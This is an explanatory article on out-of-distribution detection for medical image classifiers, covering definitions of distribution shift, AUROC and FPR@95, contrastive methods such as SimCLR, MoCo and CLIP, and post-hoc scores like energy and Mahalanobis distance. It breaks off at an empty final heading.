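# Contrastive training for out-of-distribution detection in medical imaging

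## What makes an image unfamiliar to a medical classifier

A medical image classifier takes an image, such as a photograph of a rash or a brain scan, and returns one diagnosis from a fixed list. It learns to do this from labelled examples. Out-of-distribution detection aims to pick out images unlike those examples, so that their diagnoses are checked before anyone relies on them. In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) proposed improving this detection with contrastive training, which teaches a neural network to tell individual images apart.

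*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) examines a set of teledermatology cases. About four fifths of them involved 26 common conditions, and the rest involved 199 rarer ones, some of which appeared in only one case. A classifier trained only on the 26 common conditions has no output for "none of these", so it will wrongly assign one of the 26 to a patient who has any other condition.

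The name comes out of a short calculation. A neural network called the encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, its features; Roy and colleagues used 512 of them. A final layer holds a set of weights $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each condition $c$, and combines them with the features $f(x)$ of an image $x$ to give every condition a score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

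$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_c^{\top} f(x)+b_c)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(w_{c'}^{\top} f(x)+b_{c'})}$$

The denominator sums over only the 26 conditions on the list, so their probabilities add up to 100% even when the image shows a different one. A probability of 90% for eczema means that eczema scored far higher than the other 25 conditions. The formula does not measure how closely the image resembles the training images.

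The highest softmax probability can even rise as an image's features move away from those of the training images. Suppose three conditions have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives the first a probability of 67%. Doubling every feature, with the offsets set to zero for simplicity, changes the scores to 4, 2 and 0 and raises that probability to 87%. Tripling the original features raises it to 95%. An image whose features lie well outside the range of the training set can therefore get a higher probability than an ordinary training image, provided its features point roughly towards one of the listed conditions.

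Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, note that deep classifiers tend to give high-confidence predictions on anomalous inputs. They also cite earlier evidence that the top probability is lower on anomalous images than on familiar ones, so confidence can still help detect unfamiliar images. But sometimes a classifier is more confident on unfamiliar images. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for medical images, trained a classifier to name the surgical instrument in video frames of human gallbladder operations. Its "Grasper" answers had a mean softmax probability of 79.07% on familiar frames and 94.04% on frames from another dataset, which shows robotic instruments operating on pig kidneys. The features of the pig-kidney frames clustered near those of the Grasper class, and Gutbrod and colleagues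 suspect a bias towards that label for any instrument that does not clearly belong to another class.

Low confidence is also an unreliable sign that an image is unfamiliar. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, point out that a model can be uncertain about a familiar image because two conditions look alike, because the image is noisy, or because training left the model deficient. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue more broadly that uncertainty-based detectors conflate uncertainty with being out-of-distribution, and that feature-based detectors conflate distance in feature space with being out-of-distribution. The criticism of feature-based detectors matters for contrastive training because it changes the model's features.

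### What "out-of-distribution" means

An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same population of images as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The populations may differ by disease, scanner or body part, for example. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) observed in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark built on everyday photographs, that earlier work had not defined OOD mathematically, and they proposed a definition. Let $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$ be the familiar population of image-label pairs. Another population $\mathcal{D}_{OOD}$ is OOD relative to it if, for every fraction $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there is a region that holds more than $\delta$ of $\mathcal{D}_{OOD}$ and less than any positive amount $\epsilon$, however small, of $\mathcal{D}_{ID}$. In other words, a region can contain practically all of the unfamiliar population and none of the familiar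 one. By this definition, labelled cars are OOD relative to labelled animals. Images from a second hospital may well not be OOD relative to those from the first, since many of them could just as easily have come from either.

Researchers mostly work with two loose categories, covariate shift and semantic shift. In covariate shift, the image looks different because of the scanner, stain or protocol, but the model still has the correct label. In semantic shift, the image shows something the model has no label for, such as an unseen disease. In the notation of *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), covariate shift changes only the distribution of images, P(X), while semantic shift changes both P(X) and the distribution of labels, P(Y). *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. A recognition system with no label for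 bicycles needs to detect semantic shift when a bicycle appears. It needs to detect covariate shift when used at night, because its performance may suffer even on familiar categories. An unseen skin disease photographed with an unfamiliar kind of camera involves both shifts.

Near-OOD images closely resemble the training images, while far-OOD images plainly do not. Winkens and colleagues give a patient with an atypical combination of pathologies as an example of near-OOD and the output of a completely broken sensor as an example of far-OOD. They expect a diagnostic system to encounter such patients more often than broken sensors.

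Researchers draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD differently. In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reserved near-OOD for image sets with only a semantic shift, and classed a set as far-OOD if it also had an obvious covariate shift. A year later, Zhang and colleagues found that they could no longer clearly group the OOD sets by meaning for ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 categories. They instead sorted the sets by how well existing detectors performed on them, which makes far-OOD images easier to detect by definition.

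### Cases that strain the definitions

Hong and colleagues accept the division into covariate and semantic shift for photographs of objects but reject it for medicine. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes lung opacity from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays of normal contrast. It is then given two images from patients with lung opacity, a poor-contrast X-ray and a slice from a chest CT scan. The standard taxonomy counts both as covariate shift because lung opacity is one of the classifier's labels. The poor-contrast X-ray still has much in common with the training images, so the classifier may label it correctly. But the CT slice comes from a different imaging technique, and Hong and colleagues regard any prediction on it as meaningless.

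Contextual shift is an added category for images with the wrong modality (the imaging technique) or the wrong part of the body. Semantic shift keeps its usual meaning. Covariate shift covers changes in imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group, so it includes a child's chest X-ray if the classifier was trained on images of adults.

Gutbrod and colleagues met the same difficulty with brain scans. Their classifier separates cognitively normal people from people with Alzheimer's disease on T1-weighted MRI. T1 and T2 weighting are MRI settings that make fluid look dark and bright, respectively. One of the two diagnoses still applies to the brain in a T2-weighted scan, and Gutbrod and colleagues class such scans as covariate shift, along with T1-weighted scans from one scanner model that they kept out of training. That scanner stored its images in an unusual orientation,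 so they first realigned them to match the others and avoid a second, unintended shift.

Gutbrod and colleagues classify CT scans of the same subjects as near-OOD, although the diagnoses are unchanged and a strict reading of the taxonomy would group them with the T2-weighted scans. CT is more sensitive to calcification and shows the wasting of brain tissue less clearly. Both matter for the diagnosis, so features from a CT scan may not match features from MRI. They count an image as near-OOD once its difference in context is large enough to expect unreliable classification.

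That rule is practical, but it bases the definition on the model rather than the image, and someone has to judge beforehand how well the model will perform. The classification of T2-weighted scans depends heavily on that judgement. Fluid is dark on CT and T1-weighted MRI but bright on T2-weighted MRI, so in this one respect CT is closer to T1-weighted MRI, even though the rule puts CT in the other category. Hong and colleagues would probably divide the two cases in the same way, since they list MRI as a single modality and CT as another. Gutbrod and colleagues nonetheless decline to use that taxonomy because, they say, it does not account for some semantic shifts, such as a change of species. Their own benchmarks include dog tumours and pig organs.

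Whether a difference makes an image unfamiliar depends on the classifier's task. Hong and colleagues adopt the principle that a shift matters only when it affects a factor of interest. A known object against a new background is therefore in-distribution for an object classifier but OOD for a scene classifier. In the gallbladder videos, light surgical smoke often drifts through parts of the frame that contain no instrument, and Gutbrod and colleagues found that the instrument classifier relies mainly on the regions that do, so its features probably capture little of the smoke. They suggest that the same smoke would probably matter more for an organ classifier, because it could hide the tissue. Similarly, a tumour is routine input for a tumour classifier but an anomaly for a model of healthy anatomy, so an OOD flag does not in itself indicate disease.

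The most important practical dispute is whether a detector should flag covariate shift at all. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, so a good system should still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Gutbrod and colleagues answer that medical training data are often too scarce for a model to generalise that well, and that detecting the shift may then help more than trying to make the model robust to it. For a hospital with a new scanner, flagging the shift is the safer default until someone has measured the classifier's accuracy on that scanner's images.

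### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each image an OOD score, a single number for how unfamiliar the image appears, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. Suppose a test uses 20 familiar images and 20 OOD images, with these scores:

| OOD score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 0 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| OOD images | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

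The usual summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random OOD image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random in-distribution image, with ties counting half. With 20 images of each kind, there are 400 pairs. Each of the 16 OOD images that score 80 outscores 19 in-distribution images, which makes 304 pairs. Each of the three that score 30 outscores 12, which adds 36, and the one that scores 10 outscores none. The AUROC is 340/400, or 85%.

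On the pig-kidney frames, the methods that rely on the classifier's outputs averaged an AUROC of 33.71%, largely because of the classifier's overconfident "Grasper" answers. Guessing gives 50%, and a lower AUROC means that the score usually rates unfamiliar images as more familiar than images like the training data.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector has to use one. For this reason, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, argues for also reporting FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. FPR@95 is ambiguous, though, because "positive" has two meanings in this literature.

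If OOD images are the positive class, the detector must flag 95% of them, here 19 of 20. To do that, it has to flag every image that scores 30 or more, including eight of the 20 familiar images, so FPR@95 is 40%. If familiar images are the positive class, the detector must accept 19 of those 20. To do that, it has to accept every image that scores 40 or less, including four OOD images, so FPR@95 is 20%. The detector and its AUROC of 85% are the same in both cases, but FPR@95 measures false alarms in the first and missed OOD images in the second.

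Current papers differ on whether OOD or familiar inputs are the positive class. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, as does *OOD-RL-Bench*. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, treat familiar inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows the same convention. OpenOOD switched from familiar-positive in its first version to OOD-positive in v1.5.

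Gutbrod and colleagues call OOD the positive class, but they describe FPR@95 as the rate when 95% of the in-distribution data is correctly classified, which sounds as if in-distribution were the positive class. Their FPR@95 must be the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as OOD, because their tissue-slide benchmark has 251 familiar test images and its FPR@95 figures for individual datasets are multiples of 1/251 (3.59%, for instance, is 9 out of 251).

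### What a flag can trigger

The simplest response to a flag is for the system to abstain and pass the case to a clinician. Both Roy and colleagues and Winkens and colleagues have this safeguard in mind. Roy and colleagues also penalized needless abstentions, half as much as wrong diagnoses, in a rough weighting that a dermatologist checked.

Hong and colleagues recommend a different response to each kind of shift. Software should outright reject images with a contextual shift, such as a CT slice sent to an X-ray model, since the shift usually reflects an input error or an attack. If an image shows a disease absent from the training data, a physician can label it and developers can use it to update the model. Covariate-shifted images can also be used in later training, to widen the range of scanners and patients the model handles. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds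 that risks and remedies differ even among shifts of the same type.

A clinician cannot tell from an OOD score alone which of these responses is right. The unseen disease, the new scanner and the misdirected CT slice can all produce the same score, so the clinician has to work out the cause. A flagged diagnosis may also be correct, as it may have been for the poor-contrast X-ray. Nor does the absence of a flag mean that the diagnosis is right. Roy and colleagues' best set of models named the right condition in 76.3% of test cases with familiar diseases, so nearly one in four of those diagnoses was wrong.

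## How contrastive training works

Ordinary supervised (cross-entropy) training rewards an encoder only for features that help pick the correct label. Contrastive training rewards it for giving matching images similar features and non-matching images different features. Winkens and colleagues used a form called instance discrimination for OOD detection, in which two images match only if they are altered copies of the same original, so the training needs no labels. They started from SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues developed on everyday photographs in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020).

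### SimCLR step by step

SimCLR trains on batches of $N$ images, 4,096 by default. It makes two copies of each image, $2N$ in total, and alters each copy at random by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. From a photograph of a rash, one copy might show the edge of the rash with a bluish tint and the other a blurred view of the whole rash. These alterations, called augmentations, determine which differences the encoder learns to ignore.

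Each copy passes through the encoder, which produces its features $h$ (2,048 numbers in the standard set-up). A second, much smaller network called the projection head then turns $h$ into a shorter list $z$ of 128 numbers. SimCLR compares two copies by the cosine similarity of their lists:

$$\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)=\frac{z_i^{\top}z_j}{\lVert z_i\rVert\,\lVert z_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in $z$ doesn't change the result, whereas doubling a classifier's features can raise its top softmax probability.

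For a copy $i$, called the anchor, and its partner $j$ from the same original image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j}=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The index $k$ in the denominator runs over every copy in the batch except the anchor. This includes the partner and $2(N-1)$ copies of other images, called negatives. (They are unrelated to the negative class in a false positive rate.) The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, and the loss, which uses the natural logarithm, approaches 0 as the fraction approaches 1. Each copy serves as the anchor once, and SimCLR adjusts the encoder and the projection head to reduce the average of the $2N$ losses.

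The contrastive loss uses the same softmax as an ordinary classifier, but the network chooses among the other copies in the batch instead of among diagnoses. A batch of 4,096 images contains two copies of each, so the network has to pick the anchor's partner out of 8,191 candidates. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a similar loss from a supervised objective.

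SimCLR doesn't use labels, so it also pushes apart two images of the same disease. In *A Systematic Review of Contrastive Learning in Medical AI*, Obaido, Mienye and colleagues (2026) call such pairs false negatives and warn that they can harm later diagnostic performance. Winkens and colleagues see an advantage in separating two images of one class, because the encoder has to record differences that a classifier could ignore.

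Once training ends, Chen and colleagues discard the projection head and use the features $h$. They compared $h$ with the head's output $z$ by training a linear classifier on each, with the encoder frozen, to recognise the ImageNet categories. Accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher with $h$. The network learns to treat altered copies of an image as identical, and it seems to do much of this in the head, after $h$ is computed. They also added random rotations to the augmentations, then trained small networks to tell which of four rotations an image had undergone. These networks were right 67.6% of the time from $h$ and 25.6% from $z$, where guessing gives 25%. Winkens and colleagues also use the encoder's features, rather than the contrastive head's output, to compute their OOD score.

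### What the temperature does

Suppose an anchor has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and of 0.5 and 0.1 to two other images, A and B. Dividing by the temperature, taking exponentials and working out each candidate's share of the total gives:

| | Similarity | Share at $\tau=0.5$ | Share at $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 0.9 | 60.6% | 98.2% |
| Image A | 0.5 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| Image B | 0.1 | 12.2% | 0.03% |

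At a temperature of 0.5, the loss is −log 0.606, or about 0.50, and the network can still reduce it by moving the partner closer to the anchor and the other two images farther away. At 0.1, the loss is −log 0.982, or about 0.02, so the network can reduce it very little.

The temperature also determines how much each negative affects training. The loss pushes each negative away from the anchor with a force proportional to its share. At a temperature of 0.5, the push on image A is about twice the push on image B. At 0.1, it is about 55 times as strong, so training concentrates on the negatives that most resemble the anchor. A lower temperature also increases the loss when a negative is more similar to the anchor than the partner is. If the partner had a similarity of 0.5 and image A had 0.9, the loss would be 1.30 at a temperature of 0.5 and 4.02 at 0.1.

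The similarities need some scaling, such as division by a temperature, because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1. Winkens and colleagues describe the aim as a similarity of 1 for every partner and 0 for every negative. Even if a batch of 4,096 images achieved this, at a temperature of 1 the 8,190 negatives would together outweigh the partner, and the loss would be about 8.0. At a temperature of 0.1, it would be about 0.3.

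Chen and colleagues tried four temperatures. The features gave an ImageNet accuracy of 59.7% at 0.05, 64.4% at 0.1, 60.7% at 0.5 and 58.0% at 1. But the network was best at finding partners at 0.05, with a success rate of 90.5% compared with 87.8% at 0.1, so success at the matching task is a poor guide to the quality of the features. Because the experiment measured only classification, it does not show which temperature is best for OOD detection.

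### More negatives without bigger batches

A larger batch gives SimCLR more negatives. Chen and colleagues found that this helped considerably in short training runs, but the advantage shrank or disappeared in longer ones. Large batches need a lot of hardware, and Chen and colleagues used 32 to 128 of Google's specialised processor cores. He, Fan and colleagues (2019) had already avoided the need for large batches with MoCo, the method they introduced in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*. Their machine with eight graphics processors could fit at most 1,024 images in a batch, so they stored the outputs from earlier batches and reused them as negatives.

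MoCo has two encoders. The main one turns one copy of an image into a query $q$, and the second turns the other copy into a key $k_+$. A queue holds $K$ keys from earlier batches, all from other images. The loss is

$$\ell_{\text{MoCo}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_{n=1}^{K}e^{s_n/\tau}}$$

where $s_+$ is the cosine similarity between $q$ and its matching key $k_+$, and $s_1$ to $s_K$ are the similarities between $q$ and the stored keys. After each step the newest keys join the queue and the oldest leave it. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, trained MoCo with 4,096 stored keys and only 256 images per batch.

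The difficulty is that the encoder changes during training, so old keys may no longer be comparable with new queries. MoCo therefore lets the second encoder change only slowly. If $\theta_q$ and $\theta_k$ are the weights of the main and second encoders, each step sets

$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k+(1-m)\,\theta_q$$

He et al. use a default of $m=0.999$, which moves the second encoder 0.1% of the way towards the main one at each step. A value of 0.9 worked much worse, and simply copying the main encoder gave poor results. An older design, which stores a key for every image in the training set, scored 2.6 percentage points lower than MoCo on ImageNet. He et al. attribute the gap to the older design's keys, which come from many stages of the encoder's training.

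MoCo and SimCLR also have to prevent the network from using batch normalisation as a shortcut. Batch normalisation, a common network layer, rescales each image's values using averages over a group of images. If both copies of an image are in the same group, those averages can reveal which copies belong together, and the network can lower its loss without learning better features. To prevent this, MoCo shuffles the images between processors before computing the keys, while SimCLR computes the averages across all processors.

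### Adding labels

Winkens and colleagues keep SimCLR's contrastive loss, $L_{\text{con}}$, and use labels to train a second head that predicts the class. They first train for a long time on $L_{\text{con}}$ alone, then more briefly on the sum $L_{\text{con}}+\lambda L_{\text{class}}$, where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ is its weight.

Supervised contrastive training instead uses the labels to decide which images match. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, count every image of the anchor's class as a match:

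$$\mathcal{L}_i=\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

Here $A(i)$ is the set of all copies in the batch except the anchor, $P(i)$ is the subset with the anchor's label, and $|P(i)|$ is the size of that subset. The vectors $z$ are again scaled to length 1. The formula computes SimCLR's loss for each copy in $P(i)$ and averages the results.

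Suppose image A in the earlier example shows the same condition as the anchor. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss is the average of −log 0.606 and −log 0.272, or about 0.90. The loss falls as the two matches become equally similar to the anchor, so training pulls A closer, whereas SimCLR would push it away. *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* (2025) describes the effect as a pull towards the average position of the class. If a batch contains only one image of a condition, as often happens with rare diseases, that image's only match is its own second copy, and its loss is the same as SimCLR's.

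Moving the average inside the logarithm cut ImageNet accuracy from 78.7% to 67.4%. With the average outside, Khosla and colleagues reached 81.4% on a larger network, 0.8 points above the best cross-entropy result for that network.

According to Keshtmand and colleagues, a model trained with instance discrimination learns what makes an image different from all others, while a model trained with a supervised contrastive loss learns what images of the same class have in common. Both methods are called contrastive in OOD papers, but the first encourages variation within a class and the second discourages it.

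### Why medicine suits this training

Hospitals accumulate images during routine care, but diagnostic labels take specialists' time. Obaido and colleagues add that specialists often disagree, which makes large labelled datasets even harder to build. Instance discrimination can use unlabelled images.

Azizi, Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *Big Self-Supervised Models Advance Medical Image Classifications*, had 15,340 training cases from a teledermatology service, labelled by a panel of dermatologists. They added unlabelled images from the same service, for a total of 454,295 images for contrastive training. They ran SimCLR on ImageNet, then on the skin images, and then trained the whole network on the labelled cases. The best network, which also had contrastive training on pairs of photographs from the same patient case, identified the correct condition 70.0% of the time. A network of the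 same design that began with supervised training on ImageNet was correct 63.4% of the time.

That additional stage is Multi-Instance Contrastive Learning, or MICLe. A teledermatology case may include up to six photographs, taken from different angles or in different light. MICLe draws a batch of cases instead of images. If a case has two or more photographs, it picks two at random, alters each and treats them as a match. If there is only one, it makes two altered copies, as SimCLR does. The loss is the same as in SimCLR. MICLe needs no diagnosis, but it assumes that all photographs in a case show the same condition. Azizi and colleagues had removed cases with several skin conditions from their labelled set, which made that assumption safer than it would be in an unfiltered archive.

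MICLe accounts for little of the improvement. The best network reached 69.4% without it. In a comparison with shorter training, MICLe added 1.2 points to one network and only 0.1 to another, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The saving in labels is more impressive, because with MICLe the two networks matched their supervised baselines using 20% and 30% of the labelled cases.

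The benefit also depends on the type of image. For chest X-rays, where Azizi and colleagues used SimCLR without MICLe, the average AUROC for five findings rose only from 76.3% to 77.3%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text*, also found that contrastive training on images alone added little. They attribute this to the similarity of medical images, which differ between classes only in fine detail.

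### Matching images with text

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' method, ConVIRT, matches each X-ray with its radiology report. Radiologists already write these reports, so they don't have to write extra descriptions for training. ConVIRT passes an altered copy of the X-ray through an image encoder and a random sentence from the report through a text encoder. Training makes the two outputs more similar to each other and less similar to the outputs of other pairs. They trained one image encoder on about 217,000 pairs of chest images and reports, and another on 48,000 pairs of bone images and reports. On four diagnostic tasks, these encoders needed only a tenth of the labelled data to match or beat encoders pretrained on ImageNet.

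Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, simplified ConVIRT and trained it on 400 million images and captions from the internet. The result was CLIP. For a batch of $N$ pairs, CLIP computes the cosine similarity $s_{ik}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $k$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ik}/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(s_{ki}/\tau)}\right]$$

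The first term measures how well the model matches each image to its own caption, and the second how well it matches each caption to its own image. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusted the temperature during training, starting from 0.07. A trained CLIP model can classify an image by comparing it with the written names of the candidate classes, so a user can add a class by typing its name. This has also interested researchers who want to detect diseases absent from the training data.

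Reports are an imperfect substitute for labels. Obaido and colleagues point out that reports contain negations such as "no pneumothorax", hedged statements and stock phrases, and may omit something visible in the image. Two patients with normal X-rays may have almost identical reports, yet the loss treats each report as wrong for the other patient's image.

### Methods without negative pairs

Negatives prevent a failure called collapse. If training only rewarded similarity between matching copies, the encoder could score perfectly by producing the same features for every image. SimCLR's loss penalises this heavily, because the matching copy would be indistinguishable from the negatives. In a batch of 4,096 images, the loss would be log 8,191, or about 9.0, the same as for random guessing.

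Several popular methods avoid collapse without negative pairs. *Bootstrap your own latent* (2020) introduced BYOL, in which a network takes one copy of an image and predicts a second network's output for the other copy. The second network is a slowly updated version of the first, as in MoCo. Shi, Luo and colleagues observe in *Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) that nothing in BYOL's objective rules out collapse, though the method works well in practice. DINO also trains one network to reproduce the output of a slowly updated second one. VICReg and Barlow Twins instead use statistics of the whole batch. Both discourage different features from carrying the same information, and VICReg also requires each feature to vary from image to image.

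Methods without negatives suit medical imaging because they depend less on large batches, and high-resolution scans limit the batch size. They also do not push apart the representations of two patients with the same disease. However, they do not directly train the model to tell individual images apart, which Winkens and colleagues rely on for OOD detection.

The boundary between contrastive and non-contrastive methods is easy to miss because the methods are so similar. Obaido and colleagues, for example, list BYOL and DINO as variants of contrastive learning. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that SimCLR's architecture resembles those of VICReg and Barlow Twins. In *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (2022), Garrido, Chen and colleagues constructed contrastive and covariance-based losses that are equivalent under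 limited assumptions.

*Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2025) compared methods with and without negative pairs on 11 medical datasets, treating each dataset in turn as in-distribution and the others as OOD. With one common network design, the average AUROC was 89% for SimCLR and 91% for a later version of MoCo, which both use negative pairs, and 90% for VICReg and 85% for BYOL, which do not. In these mostly far-OOD comparisons, methods that use negative pairs were not consistently better at detection than those that do not.

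## How features become an out-of-distribution score

Developers need a rule to turn the features from contrastive training into an OOD score, which measures how unfamiliar an image is. The rules below are post-hoc, meaning they work on a trained network without retraining it. In the formulas, a higher score means a more unfamiliar image, although many papers use the opposite sign.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

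The simplest rule looks at the classifier's highest softmax probability:

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_c p(c\mid x)$$

This is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) score. It relies on the classifier assigning no class a high probability when an image is unfamiliar. This can fail, as with the overconfident "Grasper" predictions on pig-kidney frames.

The energy score uses the class scores that go into the softmax function, called logits. With $\ell_c(x)$ as the logit for class $c$,

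$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-T\log\sum_c\exp(\ell_c(x)/T)$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, which *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) sets to 1. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 67% and an energy of −2.4. Adding 10 to each logit leaves the probability at 67% but lowers the energy to −12.4. Energy can therefore flag an image that matches every listed diagnosis poorly, even if one matches much better than the others. But like the softmax score, it can make an image appear more familiar as its features grow. Doubling the features, as in the earlier example, lowers the energy from −2.4 to −4.1.

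An encoder trained only by instance discrimination has no diagnostic logits, so neither score applies until someone trains a classifier on top. Models like CLIP can use text instead. Maximum concept matching compares an image with written descriptions, such as "a healthy brain MRI", converts the cosine similarities into softmax probabilities and uses the highest as the score. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, note that this is equivalent to MSP with image-text similarities in place of logits.

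### Distance to a class

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from those of a class, relative to how much the class itself varies. For a class $c$ with $N_c$ training images, the developer computes the average features and the covariance matrix:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:y_i=c}f(x_i),\qquad \Sigma_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:y_i=c}(f(x_i)-\mu_c)(f(x_i)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

The diagonal of $\Sigma_c$ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record how pairs of features vary together. The squared distance is

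$$d_c^2(x)=(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

and the OOD score is the smallest $d_c^2(x)$ over all classes.

Suppose a class has two uncorrelated features, centred at (0,0), with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2,0) and (0,2) are each at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the centre. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared difference by that feature's variance, which gives 2²/4 = 1 for the first point and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second. The first point is one standard deviation from the centre, which is unremarkable for a member of the class, while the second is four standard deviations away.

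This calculation treats each class as a Gaussian, a single bell-shaped cloud of points. Winkens and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian to each class and use its probability density as the score. With the sign reversed, their formula is

$$s(x)=\min_c\left[d_c^2(x)+\log\left((2\pi)^n\det\Sigma_c\right)\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of features. The determinant, $\det\Sigma_c$, grows with the volume that the class occupies. A broad class spreads its probability thinly, so the logarithm adds a penalty.

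The penalty can change which class fits best. The class at (0,0) has a determinant of 4 × 0.25 = 1, whose logarithm is 0. Suppose a second class is centred at (4,3), with both variances equal to 4. Its determinant is 16 and the logarithm is 2.77. The point (4,0) has a squared distance of 4 to the first class and 2.25 to the second, so distance alone favours the second. With the penalty, the totals are 4 and 5.02, and the first class fits better. (The factor $(2\pi)^n$ adds the same amount to both.)

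Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the more common version, which uses one covariance matrix for all classes. This matrix is the average of the class matrices, weighted by the number of images in each class. Its log-determinant is the same for every class and can be left out.

### Subtracting the background

Plain Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed relative Mahalanobis distance as a remedy:

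$$s_{\text{rel}}(x)=\min_c\left[d_c^2(x)-d_0^2(x)\right]$$

Here $d_c^2$ uses the shared covariance matrix, and $d_0^2$ is the squared distance to a single background Gaussian fitted to all training images regardless of class.

If we add a class with the same size and variances as the one at (0,0), but centred at (0,3), the background Gaussian is centred at (0,1.5). Its variance is 4 for the first feature and 2.5 for the second. The second variance is larger than the variance within each class because the class centres differ on that feature.

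| Point | Squared distance to nearest class | Squared distance to background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| (6,0) | 9 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| (0,1.5) | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Plain distance gives (6,0) and (0,1.5) the same score. Relative distance flags only (0,1.5), which lies between the two classes, as an unseen disease might. The point (6,0) is unusual only on the first feature, which doesn't distinguish the classes, so relative distance doesn't flag it and wouldn't flag (60,0) either. If a new scanner shifted only the first feature, relative distance would not detect the change.

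Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in real features. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and used CIFAR-10, which has ten different categories, as OOD. They then split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from independent directions in feature space:

$$d^2(x)=\sum_j \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $l_j$ is the image's displacement along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the training features in that direction. The OOD images stood out in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the others they were about as far from the class centres as familiar images were, and those directions made up much of the total. Relative distance reduced their contribution to nearly zero, and the AUROC rose from 75% to 81%. The advantage disappeared in one large pretrained network after further training on CIFAR-100, where plain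 distance reached 94.4% and relative distance 93.1%.

The directions that relative distance cancels may still help detect other shifts. Yang, Kar and colleagues studied classifiers trained on one kind of image, such as colon tissue slides. In nearly all their tests, unfamiliar images deviated more than familiar ones along directions that carry little class information. Relative distance therefore looks better suited to unseen diseases than to unseen scanners. Plain distance seems to have the opposite strengths. Hong and colleagues report that it tends to do well on contextual shift and poorly on semantic shift.

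### Distance to individual training images

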